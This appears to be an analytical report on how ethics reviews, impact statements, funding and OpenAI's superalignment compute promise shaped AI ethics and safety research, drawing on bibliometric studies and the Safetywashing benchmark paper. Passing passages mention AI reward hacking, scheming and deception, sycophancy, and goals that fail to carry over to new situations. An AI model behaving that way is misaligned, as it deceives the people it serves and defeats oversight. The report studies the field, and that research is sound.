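The separate statement lasted one year. For 2021, the organisers replaced it with a checklist that also covered topics such as limitations and reproducibility. Authors had to answer the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" but could answer no without risking rejection for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the programme, explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

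The chairs hoped that authors would consult the checklist while writing and think about such issues earlier. But the change also gave authors a reason to write less about harm, because any discussion of it now counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. The organisers allowed one more page to make up for this, but authors could fill it with technical results.

Ethics review continued, and the organisers described it as educational. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. Eight papers were accepted only on condition that their authors dealt with an ethical problem, and all eight eventually appeared. The chairs rejected one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds.

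Reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have given an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but whether a paper received ethical scrutiny still depended heavily on who read it.

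NeurIPS has kept its checklist, and other conferences have adopted similar rules. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced a compulsory checklist for its 2022 conference on language technology. *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces the NeurIPS instructions, under which the organisers will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Answering "No" or "NA" is generally not a reason for rejection under those instructions.

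By 2026 the question covered positive as well as negative impacts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "No" and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) answers "NA" and adds that its many potential consequences need no specific mention. These answers show how little the form requires, though two papers cannot show how most authors respond.

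### Looking for a changed research question

The most direct evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions, confirmed 446 by hand, and compared each with the original submission on the point the reviewer had raised.

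In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In the remaining 76, or 17 percent, they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people, adding safety evaluations or obtaining approval from an ethics board.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. After a rejection, the original reviewers no longer had influence, and new ones might not notice the same problem. The team invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed. One of them had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

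The 17 percent figure could understate or overstate the effect. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. It may also include authors who added an evaluation for unrelated reasons, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often that happens. Many of the flagged papers that were left unchanged may have needed no change, if ICLR's reviewers flagged papers as readily as NeurIPS's did in 2021. At NeurIPS that year, two ethics reviewers read most of the flagged papers, and in about 35 percent of those cases both found no ethical problem.

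Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in projects already under way, whereas a review panel at Stanford intervened before the research began. Applicants for funding from one of the university's AI institutes had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute first judged the proposals on merit. A panel from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science then commented on those the institute wanted to fund, and researchers received no money until they had completed the process.

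The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a later survey, 58 percent of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and four interviewees could name a specific change. One engineer was planning a project on well-being in buildings, with privacy as one of the concerns. After the panel reacted strongly, the engineer said, "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed research question.

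This is the clearest example of redirection in these studies, but it is a single case, and the word "might" leaves some doubt about whether the change happened. The people who designed the panel also wrote the study, although researchers from outside the programme conducted the interviews. Because the rule controlled access to money, the case cannot show what the panel's arguments would have achieved alone.

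Early timing may not be enough either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked applicants in nanoscience to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields, as the Stanford panel did for every project it reviewed.

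### Empty compliance or a slow habit

Critics of compulsory statements think they encourage researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete after the research is done. Prunkl and colleagues warn that asking computer scientists to predict social consequences may trivialise a subject that takes expertise, and compare it to asking an ethicist to assess an algorithm. A bad statement may also give readers a false sense of security. Britain's main research funder dropped a separate impact section from its applications because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal.

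Supporters of impact statements expect the benefit to come slowly. A student who has to think about misuse with every paper may, years later, choose a different project. Prunkl and colleagues also think this is possible, and suggest that statements could alert officials to problems sooner and show where researchers disagree. On this view, a poor first year is weak evidence against them, since the organisers gave authors few examples and little guidance.

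So far, the studies fit the critics' account better. Authors spent little time on the statements, and most researchers whose papers were flagged left their methods alone, even after such reviews had become routine. But these studies would miss much of the effect that supporters have in mind, because a researcher who drops a harmful idea before starting never submits a paper that could be flagged. An investigator could look for this effect by comparing the later projects of students who trained under these rules with those of similar students in a neighbouring field without them. NeurIPS also dropped the separate statement after a year, before researchers had time to form a habit of writing one.

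### Ethics staff inside companies

Technology companies hired people to put their principles into practice, and critics accused the companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their commitment to ethics in order to protect their reputations. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people to learn what such staff could do. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The team contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

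Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but did not have to follow their advice. Product managers controlled a project's time and money, and senior managers judged them by launches and by measures such as revenue or monthly users. An ethics worker could recommend testing a system on different groups of people, but usually could not delay its release until the tests were done. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive.

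Ethics staff also found it hard to prove the value of their work in figures. One intern had to look for evidence that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, but never saw any that was good enough. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Company ethics staff had the most effect when they joined a project early, had an influential ally or could present a problem as a product defect. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This is close to the reverse of relabelling, since Kate was doing ethics work under an ordinary commercial name. A count of projects labelled "ethics" would therefore omit her work.

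A few companies had made an impact assessment compulsory at the start of development. If it identified a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. Interviewees who described this system mostly liked it, because it did not depend on one person's ability to persuade others. Elsewhere, people who raised concerns felt that they were risking their careers, and those from marginalised groups often felt this most. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

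Ali and colleagues describe the result as a kind of decoupling in which the staff did real work, but that work was only loosely connected to what the company released. The interviews support this well for the people who took part, but they may not represent the industry. Frustrated employees could have been keener to talk, and confidentiality agreements may have kept others silent. Some outside evidence is consistent with the finding. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said that organisations had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics staff. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

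The interviews mainly concern products, so they provide less evidence about which questions company scientists studied. Companies hired specialists to lead research on fairness and transparency, which probably added to the work on those subjects. But public pressure, new evidence of biased systems and the companies' own principles all appeared within a few years, and the interviews are not enough to separate their effects.

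Companies have disbanded some of the best-known AI ethics teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI. Companies rarely publish how many people do this work, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it continues in 2026 under other names.

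## The growth of "AI safety" as a research label

While companies were breaking up some of their ethics teams, AI safety was becoming an ordinary subject at the conferences that had tried out impact statements. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

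### Three public documents and the money around them

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about machines more intelligent than humans. It then published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Within days Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, pledged $10 million for such research. In July the institute chose 37 projects for its first grants.

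The pledge came so soon after the letter that Musk and the organisers had probably discussed it beforehand. In that case the letter did not cause the grants, because both were parts of one plan. The letter may still have encouraged people to apply, although $10 million would have attracted applicants without it. Comparing the winners' later papers with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, much as Myers did for medical researchers, would show whether the money led anyone to change research topic.

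Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that research on the subject increased significantly from 2015. The letter and the grants may have contributed, but machine learning was also improving quickly in those years, which gave researchers a separate reason to think about safety.

The second document, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was a research agenda that researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. It turned a largely philosophical worry into questions that a machine-learning researcher could test. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems. A system may cause harmful side effects while pursuing its task, or find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking). It may take dangerous actions while it is still learning, or fail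 when conditions differ from those in training. The remaining problem, scalable oversight, is how people can supervise a system when they cannot check everything it does. Researchers were already working on some of these problems, especially changes in conditions after training, so the paper partly gave a common name to existing work.

Funding for AI safety research grew sharply after the paper appeared, but for other reasons. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest donor, increased its spending on technical safety from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 dated events and grants published on the forum LessWrong. A single grant for the general support of OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total, and the foundation had already named AI risk as a priority in May 2016,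 a month before the paper appeared.

The paper more plausibly influenced the content of research. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train chatbots, back to the paper through a 2017 study that used people's judgements to train an AI system. But Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the 2017 study, so the paper may have described research they already intended to do. By the dataset's estimate, preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time most researchers no longer regarded it as a safety topic. A count of safety papers would therefore miss most of this growth.

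In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many scientists. Some of the funding that people associate with the statement was already planned by then. Britain had announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April, and the US National Science Foundation had already invited proposals for a $20 million programme on safe learning systems. In July, OpenAI promised computing power for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Its chief executive had signed the statement, so the same concerns may have led to both.

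The number of safety papers jumped at about the right time, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 by Silva and Oduro's count, and their share rose from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and researchers could now study misbehaviour in a product that millions of people used. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that all research on large language models grew by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024. Safety research could have grown quickly as part of that growth even if nobody had signed anything.

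### How the definition changes the count

ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, defines AI safety broadly, as research to ensure that AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says this usually includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but leaves out most research on privacy and theoretical arguments about fairness. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field criticised the wider use of the label to cover bias and labour issues as well as existential risk, while others praised it.

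Using this definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, when yearly output grew by 312 percent. Both put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research.

ETO's *AI safety* has the latest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. It counts 11,829 articles by authors in the United States, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety now makes up roughly 3 percent. ETO has changed its data and classification since the earlier editions, which may explain part of the rise. Safety makes up about 4.5 percent of American AI articles and 1.5 percent of Chinese ones, but over the period safety research grew by 365 percent in China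 and 66 percent in the United States.

Silva and Oduro use a much narrower definition. They count research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general reliability in a separate category. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a forum post with a public dataset, applies a similar definition to three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety's share of papers at these conferences rose from 0.3 percent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 percent (999 papers) in 2026, not counting that year's last conference. The two counts agree closely where they overlap, but both used language models from the same company, DeepSeek, and almost identical categories, so they could share the same mistakes.

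| Count | Literature covered | Definition | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad | About 3% (calculated) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two conferences, 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |

ETO uses the broadest definition of safety but finds the smallest share because it compares safety with everything written about AI in English, including nearly 200,000 articles on medicine. The other two counts cover only leading conferences, where safety is a more popular topic.

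The number of papers counted as safety research depends on the definition used. When Silva and Oduro screened 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, they classified only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 10 percent as ethics and 32 percent as general machine learning. The definition also affects the relative size of the fields. Across similar sets of conferences, Roytburg and Miller found about as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959), whereas Silva and Oduro found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

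Neither narrow count can be used to determine whether researchers changed their work or only relabelled it, because the software read only titles and abstracts, where authors describe their work as they want it to be seen. Some of the growth must reflect new work, since Silva and Oduro find that papers on attacking or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent of safety research between 2020 and 2025, and many of these papers concern chatbots that did not exist in 2020. But a researcher who used to fool image-recognition systems and now fools chatbots would enter their safety count for the first time, perhaps while using much the same methods.

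In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, and one of the two researchers annotated every title and abstract by hand with the risks and remedies it discussed. The totals are nearly equal because of how they collected the papers, not because the fields are known to be similar in size. Both groups study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over the years. The subjects could be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may simply be making all abstracts sound alike.

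Universities produce most of the published research. In ETO's latest figures, the ten most prolific companies account for at most 1,787 safety articles, about 3 percent of the total. The companies' share is higher at the top conferences, where *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found Google DeepMind authors on 107 papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. These three companies contributed to at most a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers. But companies devote more of their own output to safety than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI from prominent companies and universities, and classed 20 percent of the company papers (255 of 1,272) and 14 percent of the university papers (438 of 3,140) as safety and reliability research.

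Company papers cluster in a few areas. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found none specifically on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. By 2026 the three big conferences had accepted 45 papers on that subject from all institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that company work concentrated on testing and alignment, with little on the risks that appear after release. Testing and alignment research also help a company sell its product, so commercial interest could explain this pattern as well as safety rhetoric could.

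### When safety scores measure general ability

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare AI models. If a model can do better on a safety benchmark merely by being more capable, a company can present gains in general capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this is possible.

They began with 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gives each model *i* a single capability score:

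Capability(*i*) = Σ *z*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

Here *z* is the model's rescaled score on test *j*, and *v* is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues next ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

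ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In this formula, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The formula assumes that no two models tie. The result is 1 if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

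| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising work on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
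| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, so a developer could raise many of these scores by training a larger model. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

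Ren and colleagues suggest three ways ordinary research comes to count as safety research. People may assume that anything from a safety team is relevant to safety, companies may want to look responsible, and academics may describe their work as safety research to please funders. Nanotechnology executives described this last kind of relabelling. However, the study presents no data on grants or motives, and its correlations cannot show what researchers would have worked on if the label had been different.

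A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless for safety. A more capable model may repeat fewer falsehoods, which is a benefit even if nobody worked on it specifically. Some benchmarks work well when researchers use them as intended. The Brier score, which rewards a model for being both accurate and realistic about its uncertainty, has a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. It can still show whether a new technique improves one model's uncertainty estimates, because the underlying model stays the same. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will keep using benchmarks only as intended. They point out that Google DeepMind has reported one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators included that part only for comparison.

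Defenders of alignment research have a more fundamental reply, which Ren and colleagues themselves describe. A system might carry its abilities into a new situation but not its intended goals, and tests on ordinary tasks would not reveal this. Ren and colleagues answer that, if so, current benchmarks fail to measure the problem. Both sides may be right. The defenders' reply is a reason to build better tests. It also weakens the study's most sweeping conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, because poor tests cannot show that a theory is wrong.

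Ren and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS in 2024. Their summary for other safety researchers, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, recommends working on problems that larger models will not solve. Silva and Oduro later cited the study as a reason to exclude general gains in reliability from their count. To prove relabelling, an investigator would have to follow particular research groups over time and have specialists judge their experiments blind.

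### Donors, fellowships and jobs

Much of the field's early money came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported soon afterwards that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI".

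*A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $335 million in individual grants from 2024 to mid-2026. It finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, largely because of new national institutes and British grants. Its totals include only the grants found by its author, who searched recent years more thoroughly.

According to Silva and Oduro, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group of researchers who share commitments, methods and funding sources. It developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary. Transformer reports, for example, that the safety evaluator METR began as a project of another non-profit and has recruited staff from AI companies and from a foundation that funds the field. Such a close network can quickly create jobs for people working on a shared concern, but its members may also easily mistake their agreement with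 one another for evidence.

Fellowships bring new people into the field. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS led 48 of the papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, more than any other organisation on the post's list. Myers found that established scientists rarely change subject for money, so early-career programmes are a likely place for researchers to be redirected towards safety. But many applicants had probably chosen safety before they applied, so a fair test of the programme's effect would compare its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected. Pay also matters, and Transformer puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI.

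The money does not match the research topics very well. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in both narrow counts, yet *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. General grants to organisations and companies' own spending must have paid for much more. Demand from students may also have changed what established academics call their work. In a 2024 paper cited by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote about why some language researchers took up the label "mechanistic interpretability": "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

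Most of the recent growth has come from people outside this network. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* linked 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 to a safety organisation or funder on its list, but only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The post estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change this conclusion. Donors may have made the field respectable enough for others to join, but they did not directly pay for most of the work those researchers published.

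### Whether safety took resources from present harms

Critics argue that talk of extinction has drawn money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a version of it in a 2023 *Science* article, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* They wrote that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev state in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) that predictions of doom shape funding priorities within effective altruism, but they analyze only three manifestos and give no funding figures.

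The case against the distraction argument is that safety is still a small part of AI research and had its own donors. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to philanthropists who were specifically worried about advanced AI. Without that worry, those philanthropists might have funded malaria nets or deworming, which effective altruists also support, rather than research on biased algorithms.

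The field's small size is weak evidence either way, because research on present harms is small too. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent of Silva and Oduro's total, while their number grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not become so popular. At the machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025, compared with 6.4 percent for safety.

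Catastrophic risk is also a smaller part of safety research than the public debate suggests. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3 percent of the safety total, on scheming and deception, dangerous abilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy models. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 101 papers in similar categories, or about 4 percent. Both counts miss the reports and blog posts where much of this work appears. Even so, most conference papers under the safety label concern subjects with more immediate uses. If fear of catastrophe attracted the resources, researchers used many of them for other work, as nanotechnologists did with money raised partly on the promise of molecular machines.

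In Roytburg and Miller's data on AI safety and AI ethics research, 83 percent of collaborations were between authors of the same type, and 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields. If the networks are separate, the fields are less likely to compete directly for staff. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the boundary may be less sharp than the collaborations suggest. These figures do not show who paid for the work.

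Competition is most likely where one organisation pays for both safety and ethics research. A company has one budget for staff, and a government may have one fund for responsible AI. Testing the distraction argument in such organisations would require staff numbers and budgets from before 2023 for each team and for other teams facing the same cuts. If ethics teams shrank more than comparable teams, mainly at companies that were expanding safety research, diversion would be the likely explanation. If they shrank just as much at companies with no safety programme, general cost-cutting would explain it better.

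For public funders, the best records would be ranked lists of proposals from before and after funding calls began to use the language of catastrophic risk. These would show whether ethics projects that once ranked high enough for a grant began to rank below safety projects of similar quality. For private donors, internal papers could show which other causes they considered and whether these ever included research on present harms.

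## OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. Unlike most corporate statements about AI safety, the announcement included measurable commitments. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had obtained so far. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

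The team needed large amounts of computing power because it planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run that system on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. The 20 percent figure was also partly a signal. When Filan (2023) asked about it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike answered that the share had to be large enough to make clear that OpenAI was serious, but that people would doubt a much larger promise, since the company also needed chips to develop its most advanced models.

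### What the 20 percent covered

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. It began by introducing the new team and wrote of "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds as though the team would receive the computing power ("compute"). Further down, it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem as a whole and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike confirmed the broader reading that summer in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". Another group might, for example, run a method the team had invented on a larger scale.

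In July 2023, OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike explained that this included everything OpenAI could already use and everything it had on order. Later purchases did not count. The South China Morning Post and S&P Global (2023) both left out "to date" when they described the promise, so readers could think OpenAI had pledged a fifth of whatever it would buy by 2027. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in making AI more capable by much more than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added that, as some people had pointed out, the promised amount might end up small compared with the company's later computing power. Leike thought it should instead be compared with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and he said the increase was a lot more than threefold. This addressed the growth of alignment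 research, but the listener had also asked about OpenAI's priorities.

OpenAI did not publish a schedule, and the team apparently had none either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the last year. The first would give the team four times as much computing power as the second.

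The timing matters a lot when a company is growing. In a hypothetical example, a company has secured 100 units of computing work and promises 20 of them to alignment. It then buys more, which raises its total use from 50 units in the first year to 400 in the fourth.

| Year | Company's total use | Alignment, spread evenly | Alignment, mostly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
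| 2 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 3 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 4 | 400 | 5 (1.3%) | 17 (4.3%) |
| All four | 750 | 20 (2.7%) | 20 (2.7%) |

Under either schedule, the company keeps its promise even though alignment gets less than 3 percent of the computing power the company uses. Under the second schedule, researchers who received 1 or 2 percent in the first two years could not prove that the company had broken the promise.

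### A new team with mostly familiar members

The new team largely continued an old one, so the announcement partly relabelled existing research. Leike posted that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He told Filan that the earlier group had two parts. One worked on current models such as GPT-4, and other teams took over that work as ChatGPT became a big product. The other, called "scalable alignment", studied problems that did not exist yet, which was "basically what the superalignment team does" now. Leike also said that OpenAI had chosen the new name to emphasise superintelligence.

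OpenAI also hoped to recruit machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, telling them that "this is your time to make the switch!" A large response would have been surprising, since Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get established medical scientists to change their research topics even moderately. The team's size suggests that the response was modest. Leike counted about 20 people in July 2023 and thought there might be 30 by the end of the year. Kahn put the number at about 25 when the team closed the following May. Some members may have left and been replaced in between, and finding out how many recruits had changed subject would require a list of them and their earlier papers.

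In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on superintelligence alignment. These were separate from the $10 million AI Safety Fund that it had announced with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that October in *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The grants may have shifted some academics' work towards alignment, but they did nothing to fulfil OpenAI's promise to devote its own chips to that research.

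The team's best-known research appeared in the same month. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's imperfect answers could outperform the weaker model. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Parts of the method were older, and the paper cites work from 2014 and 2017 on training models with unreliable labels. The main novelty was using such labels to imitate the future problem of supervising more capable systems.

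This was a change in what Leike wanted to study. He had originally planned to avoid relying on models to apply their training correctly to unfamiliar tasks, because neural networks do this badly and researchers understand it poorly. By July 2023 he thought researchers could investigate it with careful experiments, and Sutskever had been raising the question too. But Leike told Filan that a group under Collin Burns had started on it "recently". The research therefore began before the promise or at about the same time, and both may have come from the same discussions. The promise could have helped the group grow or run larger experiments, which is a weaker effect than starting the research.

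Researchers outside OpenAI took up the idea within five months, with *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the weak teacher still has to be fairly good, and that a strong model can pick up its teacher's mistakes if it trains for too long. Neither study needed a share of OpenAI's computing power. Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 to keep working on the same problems, including this one, so the research continued after the team that made it famous had disbanded.

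### The missing chips

In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into broader research. Leike then posted on X the only detailed on-the-record account from a leader of the team. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that over the previous months "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, adds that Leike complained of having too little say over the company's work. Leike was in a position to know, but he was leaving after a dispute and gave no figures.

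About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it received an ordinary share of a computing budget that managers reviewed every quarter. According to the sources, researchers could request additional "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

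Kahn's sources wanted secrecy because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing shares in the company under agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. Their agreement on the main point is substantial evidence, but colleagues from one small team may have discussed their accounts with each other, and no published budget or request confirms what they said.

Two years later, in April 2026, Tech Brew summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker* that gave a more precise figure. It reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the computing power, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This fits Kahn's account, though the two reports may share sources. The invented company's late schedule would also produce a figure like this, so the refused requests are more damaging to OpenAI than the low percentage, because they suggest that the team had experiments ready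 to run. In July 2023 Leike was still saying that the team needed to work out how to use the compute wisely, so low use in the first months would have been understandable.

### OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn's article does not quote them on the 20 percent. A few days later, OpenAI wrote in an update for an international summit in Seoul that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

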